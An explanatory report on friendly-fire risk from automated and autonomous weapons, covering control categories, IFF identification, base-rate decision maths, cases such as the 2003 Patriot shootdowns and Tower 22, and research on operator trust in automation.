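# Trust in automated weapons and the risk of friendly fire

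## What friendly fire is, and what changes when a machine selects the target

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces with a weapon meant for the enemy. For most of history, it happened because a person aimed badly or mistook a friend for an enemy. Some weapons now select their own targets, and armed forces that use them have to rely on the machine not to fire on friendly forces.

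Suppose an air defence battery guards an airfield. Its crew needs ten seconds to check each object on the radar, and twelve objects arrive within a minute, so checking them all would take two minutes. The crew can let the machine fire at unchecked objects, or they can let some missiles hit the airfield. If they let it fire, every friendly pilot within range depends on the machine to distinguish a returning aircraft from an incoming missile. American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

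### What counts as fratricide

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack meant for an enemy that hits someone on the attacker's own side. Harm to civilians does not count, and military writers usually treat it separately, often as collateral damage. Training accidents do not count either, because nobody is fighting an enemy at the time, although a fault that kills someone on a firing range could also kill someone in battle. Deliberately killing a comrade is a crime and does not count as friendly fire. A weapon's own crew are friendly forces, so if it hits them in combat, that is fratricide.

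Fratricide can result from errors of position or errors of identification. A shell that falls short onto friendly trenches is an error of position, and better accuracy makes such errors rarer. In an error of identification, the weapon hits the target that a person or machine selected, but that target is a friend. Better accuracy doesn't prevent these errors and may make them worse, because an accurate weapon seldom misses the friend it was wrongly aimed at. Handing target selection to a machine mainly affects errors of identification.

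The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, uses a wider term than friendly fire. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term covers harm to civilians as well as friendly troops, and it includes excessive collateral damage. The definition is ambiguous when a crew approves a shot at what its screen shows as an enemy missile and destroys a friendly aircraft, because the crew did in one sense intend to hit that object. The definition is useful only if the crew's mistaken belief makes the engagement unintended, which is presumably the intended reading.

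### Three kinds of human control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, sorts autonomous systems by what a person can still do once the machine is running. The American directive uses nearly the same categories.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a single-use weapon that circles an area in search of a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an operator flew earlier versions for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive, when the munition could pursue the chosen target even if the data link dropped. The American definition also covers homing missiles that find their target after launch.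 Nobody checks what the seeker on such a missile detects, so the operator has to choose a time and place to fire that should leave only the intended target in the seeker's view. If a friendly vehicle drives into that view, the missile may hit it even though a person approved the launch.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself unless a watching operator stops it. Patriot works this way in its automatic mode. The crew can in principle always step in, but Scharre points out that correcting a failure takes time, because signals take time to travel and a person needs time to see that something is wrong and work out what to do. If the missile reaches its target in that time, the crew can only stop the system from firing on the next aircraft.

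A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no operator able to step in during the attack. The usual example is Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and detects and destroys radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon from the start. Whoever launches a Harpy has to know beforehand that no friendly radar of a matching kind will be transmitting in the area it searches.

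The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", and it expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. This covers both a Patriot battery in automatic mode and a drone hunting vehicles beyond a hill, although people tend to call older air defence systems "automated" and newer camera-guided drones "autonomous". With both, the question for friendly troops is whether the machine will recognise them after a person has switched it on. The battery stands still with its crew at the controls, while the drone flies away from its operators, may lose contact with them, and may be over ground where the two sides are mixed. These differences affect how likely a mistake is and whether anyone can stop it.

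The hardware doesn't determine a weapon's category either. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which is the supervised category, and by some measures the drone could carry out a whole mission alone. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous. A change in orders or software settings could put the same drone in a different category, and the troops below would see no difference.

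The boundary also blurs during a mission. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose. This matters for fratricide because twenty minutes is long enough for a friendly tank to enter the area.

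These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive. American officials were still reviewing the directive after the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of *Washington Post* reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

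### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust here is a willingness to rely on the machine when the operator cannot check its output and a mistake would have serious consequences. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving Patriot in automatic mode or approving the proposed target on the screen. Reliability is how often the machine is right, and a figure for it means little without the conditions under which it was measured. A system that identifies nearly every aircraft correctly over an empty test range may do much worse in a crowded sky.

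Trust, reliance and trustworthiness do not always go together. A crew that distrusts its weapon may still rely on it because a commander has ordered automatic mode, or because the attack leaves no time for anything else. Another crew may trust an unreliable weapon and never find out, because no friendly aircraft happens to come near. Armed forces want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Accounts of operators can miss that a pilot flying past a friendly battery relies on the weapon too. He cannot control it and may have no opinion of it, but he could be shot down if the crew's trust is misplaced.

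The directive's glossary does not define trust. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that testing, training and doctrine give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and will keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot keep within them, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. This is institutional confidence, formed before any crew has used the weapon in war. The crew may not share it, and it may not stay justified. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools for surveillance and decision-making. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials from three of the projects did not know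 whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, the only reliability figure available is the one testers measured before deployment, even if the battlefield has changed since.

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in a given environment and the ability to correct it when it does something else. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon who predicts its behavior wrongly can still refuse the shot. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon during the attack, so the operator must decide whether to trust it before launch, based only on a prediction of what it will do.

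### Risk, and why armed forces accept it

Risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does. The simplest way to put the two together is to multiply them:

risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure

The harm from a failure depends partly on the weapon and its surroundings and partly on how long the failure can continue. Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone can correct or stop it. An invented example shows why reliability alone is a poor guide. Suppose one weapon attacks a friend in one use out of 100, and its operator stops it after it destroys one aircraft. Another fails in one use out of 1,000, but nobody can stop it and it destroys twenty. The second weapon fails a tenth as often, but its expected loss is 0.02 friendly aircraft per use, twice the first weapon's 0.01.

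Multiplying probability by consequence hides how severe a single event could be. An air force that could absorb occasional single losses might not recover from losing twenty aircraft in an afternoon, even if the average losses are equal. This is a reason to consider probability and consequence separately, as Scharre does.

No armed force tries to eliminate this risk, because that would mean never firing. Under the Department of Defense's directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". For a commander, by this reasoning, automation is worth having if it prevents more losses to enemy action than it adds through friendly fire. The military case for automation rests on situations in which the enemy would otherwise inflict heavy losses.

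Speed is the most general of these. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, according to which the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the future and the second about present practice, but they show that planners expect pressure toward greater autonomy.

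Saturation attacks make the problem of speed worse. The attacker tries to send more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle, and a crew that must approve each shot is easily overwhelmed. The American directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target equipment rather than people. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

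Jamming is another reason to let a weapon select its own targets. An operator who approves targets from a distance needs a radio link, and if an enemy blocks it, a weapon that must wait for approval is useless. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. But the radio link also carries the order to abort, so when it is jammed, the operator cannot stop an autonomous weapon that is heading towards a friendly vehicle.

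Waiting to fire also carries risk. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memorandum on weapons against drones under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Keeping people in charge of every shot would not end fratricide either, since fratricide already accounted for 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations.

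### Civilian deaths and friendly deaths

Public argument about autonomous weapons has mostly concerned civilians. CNA reviewed four years of UN talks and found that the risk of civilian casualties was the predominant concern. Nongovernmental organisations pressed it hardest, while military leaders had "additional concerns about friendly fire". Campaigners' emphasis has changed little since. Adevărul reported that the United States and Russia secured the removal of a requirement for a person to verify machine-identified targets from the draft text at the Geneva talks, and that Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch then warned of more harm to civilians and less accountability. Requiring a person to verify targets could also protect friendly troops, because that person might recognise them as well as civilians.

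Settings where autonomous weapons pose little risk to civilians are not always safe for friendly forces. CNA suggests that states might begin using these weapons where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as in air defence and undersea warfare. That is sensible advice for protecting civilians, but in air defence, friendly aircraft share the sky with the enemy's, often while returning to the bases the missiles defend.

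## How a weapon system tells friend from enemy, and why rare errors matter

An air defence crew usually fires at something it can see only as a symbol on a screen. Combat identification is the process of deciding whether the object it represents is friend, enemy or neutral. Software does some of this work and people do the rest. The steps below are in their usual order, although a real system repeats several of them every few seconds.

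### From a radar echo to an identity

No system can identify an object that its sensors have not detected. Small drones return a faint radar echo, and low-flying objects can stay hidden behind hills or below the radar horizon. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's review found that no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The port's loudspeaker had broadcast an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the impact.

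After the radar detects an object several times, the system combines the detections into a track, a record of the object's position, course and assigned identity. The system may combine two aircraft flying close together into a single track. When a friendly and an enemy aircraft cross paths, it may attach new detections to the wrong tracks and swap the aircraft's identities. Early tests of Mode 5, the newest military identification signal, produced false targets and track swapping, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). A swapped identity can do more harm than a missing one because the crew has no obvious reason to check it.

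The system can then use IFF (identification friend or foe) to send the object a coded radio signal, to which friendly transponders reply. In the current military version, the interrogator transmits on 1,030 megahertz and receives replies on 1,090, as Armada International's *À La Mode* explains. An enemy without the right equipment and codes cannot produce a valid reply, so a valid reply is very strong evidence of a friend, provided that the system matches it to the right track.

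Silence is much weaker evidence, because a friend will also fail to answer if its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. A hill or the aircraft's own wing may block the signal, and an airliner has no military code. The equipment that sends the query may also be faulty, which can make every friend in range appear silent at once. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had an IFF fault when it shot down an American fighter in 2024. Even afterwards it can be hard to tell which end failed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes the missing reply from the British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 to either the aircraft's transponder or the battery's ability to receive the signal.

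Human pilots have also taken a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after IFF interrogations failed, killing 26 people (The EurAsian Times, *Hornet Downs Eagles*, 2026). Despite its name, IFF identifies only friends, and only those that carry a transponder. The second limit is one reason some drone designers have turned to recognition by camera.

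Speed, height and heading help a weapon system classify an object that does not answer its identification signal. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, flies straight at the radar it is attacking. But a friendly aircraft descending towards a base beside the battery also flies roughly straight at the radar, and poor tracking data can show the wrong speed or angle for it. In 2003 Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, noted that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the fault, and operator training did not cover it.

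An aircraft's position can also help identify it. Commanders can set routes, heights and times for friendly aircraft returning to base, and crews presume that traffic inside these safe corridors is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended such corridors after it examined Patriot's performance in Iraq. They work only if pilots and crews follow the same plan. A pilot with a damaged aircraft or little fuel may have to leave the corridor, and a battery may be using an outdated map. An enemy who learns the route can also fly along it.

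The crew of a radar aircraft that has tracked a fighter since take-off can reasonably identify it as friendly even if its transponder has since failed. They can pass that identification to a battery over a data link such as Link 16, the network American and allied forces use to exchange tracks. In 2003 this often did not happen. The Defense Science Board found that the links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall architecture were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case. According to Brookings, its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. Better links would have helped that crew, but they can also spread one station's wrong label to every screen in the network.

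Finally, software or an operator assigns the track an identity, such as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. "Unknown" is often the right label, but the crew must still decide whether to fire, and an attack may leave them only seconds. A rule may then determine how to treat the track. If the rule treats as hostile any aircraft that gives no IFF reply, flies outside a corridor and heads for the battery, a friendly aircraft with an electrical failure could meet all three conditions. One broken generator may therefore produce what look like three independent signs of an enemy.

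### Mode 4, Mode 5 and how far the newer one has spread

Mode 4 was the standard secure identification friend or foe (IFF) signal of the United States and its allies for decades, and was in use over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "performed very poorly" there. The board was not surprised, since many training exercises had shown the same weakness, but said it remained puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

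The replacement, Mode 5, was already under way. Armada International traces it to a requirement the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1995, and NATO members committed to it in 2002. It uses stronger encryption and a more modern signal, and it changes its code every few seconds. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes two further changes directly relevant to fratricide.

Each transponder waits a random, slightly different time before replying so that the interrogator can separate the answers. Aircraft in close formation receive the interrogator's question at almost the same moment. If they all answered at once, their replies would overlap and jam one another, and several aircraft might appear on the screen as one blob.

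The other is "lethal interrogation", a last query that a platform sends just before it releases a weapon. A Mode 5 transponder replies even if the pilot has left it in standby. This removes one reason a friendly aircraft might fail to reply, but it does not help an aircraft whose transponder is not working.

Some Mode 5 equipment also broadcasts an aircraft's position and velocity in encrypted form to other friendly aircraft. A friendly receiver can pick up the broadcast without first sending a query. The new transponder the US Army is buying for its aircraft has this function, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026).

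A working transponder and interrogator are not enough if the answer never reaches the crew that is about to fire, as a joint test of Mode 5 showed in June 2013. The American services and their allies flew 272 sorties off the US East Coast. Equipment from different manufacturers proved largely compatible, but DOT&E found that Patriot and Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system, both needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. Aegis could not come online at the start because the published procedure for starting its interrogator was wrong. Some command systems could identify a friend by Mode 5 but could not pass that identity over Link 16, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. The services planned software fixes, and the results are too old to describe Patriot or Aegis today.

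The United States planned to declare full Mode 5 capability in fiscal year 2020. The National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020, according to Defense Daily's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft for IFF Mode 5 Mandate by Next June*. Armada International expected Mode 4 to remain in service for some time after the deadline, because aircraft around the world would still carry it.

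Production has been large. NAVAIR's undated *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports the 10,000th Mode 5 transponder from a single programme. BAE Systems, a major supplier, has delivered more than 16,000 transponders and 6,000 combined interrogator-transponders, according to Airforce Technology's *BAE Systems’ new IFF system gains certification for USAF F-16*, but those totals cover the company's IFF products generally, not just Mode 5 equipment. None of these figures gives the share of aircraft and batteries with a working set.

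Orders from 2025 and 2026 suggest the work was still unfinished years after the deadline. In December 2025, Portugal signed a three-year contract that includes Mode 5 transponders for five of its P-3C patrol aircraft, according to Janes. The US Army signed a ten-year contract for its new transponder in April 2026. NATO's procurement agency ordered IFF sets for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in January 2026, according to TRT Haber's *NATO'dan ASELSAN'a kritik görev*. Some of these orders replace working Mode 5 equipment. For instance, F-16s took part successfully in the 2013 test, so the new unit that BAE Systems certified for them in 2026 is not their first Mode 5 equipment.

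That F-16 unit also shows that a certified system can still need testing before it is usable. BAE Systems told D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, that the certification covered only the box and that the Air Force would now test it in the aircraft. NATO policy has nations certify both the boxes and the platforms that carry them, according to a document from the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025). A transponder that passes a bench test can still fail in an aircraft if its antenna is badly placed.

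Allies can still shoot each other down, whatever equipment they carry. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM announced that Kuwaiti forces had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack on 2 March 2026, local time, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. While the incident was still under investigation, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. It is too early to call this a failure of Mode 5, because the fault may have been in the pilot's decision, the airspace plan or the link between the two forces.

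### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose that an object is either a friend or an enemy, and that the crew must either fire or hold fire. Firing at a friend has a cost, and so does letting an enemy through. If the crew wants the lowest expected cost, it should fire only when

probability of an enemy × cost of missing an enemy > probability of a friend × cost of hitting a friend

Both probabilities have to take account of the evidence and of how common friends and enemies were to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, separates these two influences. It states that the odds of an enemy after the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the decision rule:

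likelihood ratio > (friends / enemies) × (cost of hitting a friend / cost of missing an enemy)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the object is an enemy, divided by the probability of seeing it if the object is a friend. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. A ratio of 100 means an enemy is 100 times as likely as a friend to produce the evidence.

The ratio of friends to enemies covers the objects that the battery could be looking at, and it should describe the present situation as closely as possible. If a warning satellite has just detected a missile launch towards the battery, the ratio for the next few minutes is far lower than the average for the war. The crew must not then count the same warning again as part of the evidence. Airliners and other neutral aircraft count as friends in this calculation, because the crew does not want to shoot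 them down either.

Hitting a friend can kill the crew and destroy the aircraft, and perhaps also lead other pilots to fly more cautiously or not at all. The harm from missing an enemy missile depends on what it would hit and whether anyone else could still stop it. In 2003 the coalition worried about chemical warheads, which made missing a missile seem very dangerous. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each error should get. A commander who sets an identification rule implicitly chooses the ratio between them.

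An invented example shows why an aircraft's failure to answer IFF is not enough to justify firing. Suppose that enemies never answer and that friends fail to answer 5 percent of the time. Silence is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 20. If friends outnumber enemies by 4,000 to 1, and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the crew needs a ratio above 4,000 to fire. The flight profile and other evidence would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 200. An enemy can almost never produce a valid reply, so a valid reply has a likelihood ratio close to zero, and no plausible weighting of the two errors would justify firing after one.

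Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among friends and among enemies. The pilot's electrical failure breaks that assumption if it both disables his transponder and takes him out of the corridor. The second sign then adds much less evidence than it would by itself, and a system that multiplies the two ratios anyway will be too confident that he is an enemy.

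The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Another interrogation or ten more seconds of tracking may change the ratio considerably. Waiting is the better choice whenever the crew can do so safely, which is often not possible with a ballistic missile.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The 4,000 in that example is roughly the real figure for Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection during 30 days of war, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties. That is about 4,556 friendly flights for each enemy missile, which the board rounded to 4,000 to 1.

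Assume that the system detects every missile and calls it hostile. Assume also that it wrongly calls a friendly sortie hostile once in 10,000 sorties. It then produces 9 correct hostile calls and 4.1 false ones. Friends make up 4.1 of the 13.1 calls, or 31 percent, although the system handled 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly. The share changes quickly with the false-alarm rate:

| False alarms per friendly sortie | Friends called hostile | Missiles called hostile | Share of hostile calls that are friends |
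|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. Friends are so numerous that even a tiny fraction of them can be close to the total number of enemies. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same rate of one false alarm in 10,000 would still have produced four false targets, but friends would have made up fewer than 1 in 200 of the system's hostile calls. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

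Under the decision rule, whether the crew should fire depends partly on how bad it is to hit a friend compared with missing a missile. If a system catches every missile and raises a false alarm on one sortie in 10,000, each hostile call has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. That exceeds 4,556, so the crew should fire if the two errors are equally bad, even though almost a third of its targets will be friends. If hitting a friend is more than about 2.2 times as bad as missing a missile, the crew should hold fire. At one false alarm in 1,000, the ratio falls to 1,000, and the crew should fire only if missing a missile is at least 4.6 times as bad as hitting a friend. Anyone shocked that the crew should fire when the errors are equally bad probably does not think they are, or thinks the crew could have obtained better evidence.

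Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. He called the resulting fratricide rate of 18 percent unacceptable. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500, which falls between the first two rows of the table. The comparison is rough because the table counts hostile calls, while Hawley counted actual engagements, and a crew may decline to fire on a hostile call. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the fratricide rate precisely. Even if they were independent draws from a stable process, which is doubtful, a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

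Counting by sortie understates the number of chances for error, since several radars may see the same aircraft many times on its way out and back. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". With two million observations, a false alarm on one in 10,000 would produce 200 false targets. To produce only two in the whole war, the system would need an error rate of about one per million observations.

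That calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the observations are not independent. A single wrong radar return usually disappears at the next sweep, before anyone can fire. But an aircraft with a dead transponder fails to answer every battery it passes, so errors tend to be concentrated in a few flights. To estimate the risk to friendly pilots, a tester therefore needs the rate of errors that last long enough to cause a launch.

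### A missed enemy at Tower 22

A crew that becomes very reluctant to call anything hostile will eventually let an enemy through. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, two anonymous officials said the base might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, so nobody tried to shoot it down. Baldor and Madhani (2024) presented this as a preliminary account in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*.

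About a week later, that explanation gave way to the military's initial assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for anyone to detect, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. An airman who had served at the base in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars had been broken 80 percent of the time he was there, which made a detection failure easy to believe.

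The Army's full investigation reached a third conclusion, blaming a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500-plus pages. At 5:30 in the morning, the watch team was tracking an American drone that was finishing its flight. A minute later, the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team and the base's powerful surveillance camera stayed on the American drone, and at 5:35 the unknown object, an attack drone, exploded in the living quarters.

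So the radar did detect something, and the friendly drone seems to have distracted the crew. The published findings do not support the story that the crew labelled the enemy drone a friend. It is not entirely clear what the crew saw, because the soldiers on watch told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens and described two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars did not classify objects as drones, so an exhausted night crew had to make that judgment. The attackers may also have timed the strike to coincide with the landing.

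If the crew had identified the drone correctly, they could have used those four minutes to send everyone to the bunkers, but they could not have shot it down. Tower 22 had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command responsible for the region, had refused the base's request for a weapon that could destroy them. It had also refused a better radar for detecting drones.

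The decision rule applies to sounding an alarm as well as to firing a missile, but the consequences are very different. A false alarm disturbs the base's sleep. Suppose that 1,000 harmless objects appear for every attack drone and that an unnecessary alarm is a ten-thousandth as bad as a missed attack. The required likelihood ratio is then 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.1, so the crew should sound the alarm even for an object that looks somewhat more like a bird than a drone. Taken literally, this would send soldiers running to the bunkers several hundred times for each real attack. They would soon start ignoring the alarm, so the estimated harm of a false alarm has to include its effect on whether soldiers believe the next warning.

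## How operators come to trust a machine too much or too little

Soldiers who have run to the bunkers hundreds of times because birds set off the alarm have correctly learned that it is usually wrong, but they may still be making a mistake if they ignore the next one. A crew whose weapon has been right for months can make the opposite mistake and stop checking it. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called under-reliance "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse".

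False alarms are a common cause of under-reliance, according to Parasuraman and Riley. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is, so most of its alarms may be false. For the same reason, many of the aircraft that an air defence system labels hostile can be friendly. Parasuraman and Riley also criticised designers and managers who automate a function without considering the effect on the operator, who is left with whatever the machine does not do, which is often the job of watching the machine, a task people do badly.

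### How trust grows and falls

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See sorted the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the machine has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. For a Patriot crew, these might be the battery's record in exercises, the rules it uses to classify tracks, and its intended use against heavy missile attacks.

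A new crew has seen little of the machine's performance, so it has to base its trust on something else, such as the machine's stated purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose trusted it highly from the start. Such trust is risky with a weapon, because a crew may know what the weapon is for without knowing that its designers did not plan for the present situation.

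Experience then changes trust, but slowly. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people could run the pumps themselves or leave them to an automatic controller. Trust fell after a fault, continued to fall for a while, and recovered gradually after the fault ended. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe this change. In its simplest form, such an equation is

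dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is what the machine can currently do, and τ is the time constant, which sets how slowly trust catches up. Suppose that trust and capability share a scale from 0 to 100, and that both stand at 95 when a fault cuts capability to 60. If τ is ten hours, trust is still about 92 after one hour and 73 after ten. An attack in the first hour would find the crew trusting the machine almost as much as before.

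The fuller model fitted to the plant experiments explained 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. But those operators could see the pumps malfunction, whereas a battery with a faulty IFF interrogator may show no sign of trouble until a friendly aircraft arrives. The crew would have no reason to lower its trust before then.

Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. Lee and See found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error. People also kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it. This is a good reason to tell crews about a weapon's known weaknesses, even if commanders fear that the crews will stop using it.

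Operators' first impressions of a machine last. If it starts out unreliable and then improves, they trust it less than its later performance warrants. Their trust holds up better if the machine starts well and then declines. Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses, but their estimates range from 60 to 90 percent. Lee and See concluded that no single level leads to distrust.

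Under-reliance can also sustain itself, because operators who distrust a machine don't use it and so don't see it improve. The problem is worst with machines that carry out actions. A soldier can ignore a device that highlights possible targets and still notice whether it was right. But a crew that never lets a weapon select its own targets learns little about how it would select them, unless the display shows what the weapon would have done.

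Operators also learn from one another. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to a warning, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. A new crew member may therefore adopt the unit's opinion of its weapon, right or wrong, before seeing it work.

### Why one level of trust is not enough

Lee and See judge an operator's trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they trust a mediocre machine almost as much as an excellent one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or only to the machine as a whole.

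An invented example shows why specificity matters so much for fratricide. Suppose that 95 of every 100 friendly aircraft answer a battery's IFF signal, and that the battery identifies 99.9 percent of those correctly. The other five are silent, and it identifies only 60 percent of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.9%

An operator who gives every identification a 97.9 percent chance of being correct is calibrated on average. He trusts identifications slightly too little when the aircraft answers, which hardly matters, and far too much when it is silent. The silent aircraft are the friendly ones that the battery is likely to propose shooting down, so his trust is most wrong when he has to decide whether to fire.

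People can distrust one part of a system without distrusting the rest. In the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently, but the operators could see which controller had failed. A crew can make this distinction only if its display shows why the system classified a track as hostile and whether any of the evidence came from a sensor that is currently unreliable.

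The US Air Force has described a similar aim. Scientific American's 2015 article *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* quotes a spokesman for an Air Force research unit who said it sought "appropriate" trust, not simply more trust. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence, replied that people already trust machines too much and need to trust them less. He may be right that too much trust is the more common error. But a crew that trusts every output less will also hesitate over correct warnings of incoming missiles, so it is better for crews to know when the system fails than to distrust it generally.

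### When operators stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a crew misses an enemy drone that set off no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as when a crew approves a shot at a friendly unit because the screen labels the unit hostile.

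Automatic mode blurs this distinction because a crew can follow a wrong identification by doing nothing. Heather Roff, who studies military ethics, told Scientific American that the Patriot display in effect warned the crew that the system would fire if they took no action. An operator who doubts the identification but freezes therefore loses a friendly aircraft that would have been spared in a mode that requires approval.

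Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, summarise flight-simulator experiments in which participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems that the aid did not point out, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. The second result is more worrying for weapons because it means that people can have the knowledge to catch an error and still not use it.

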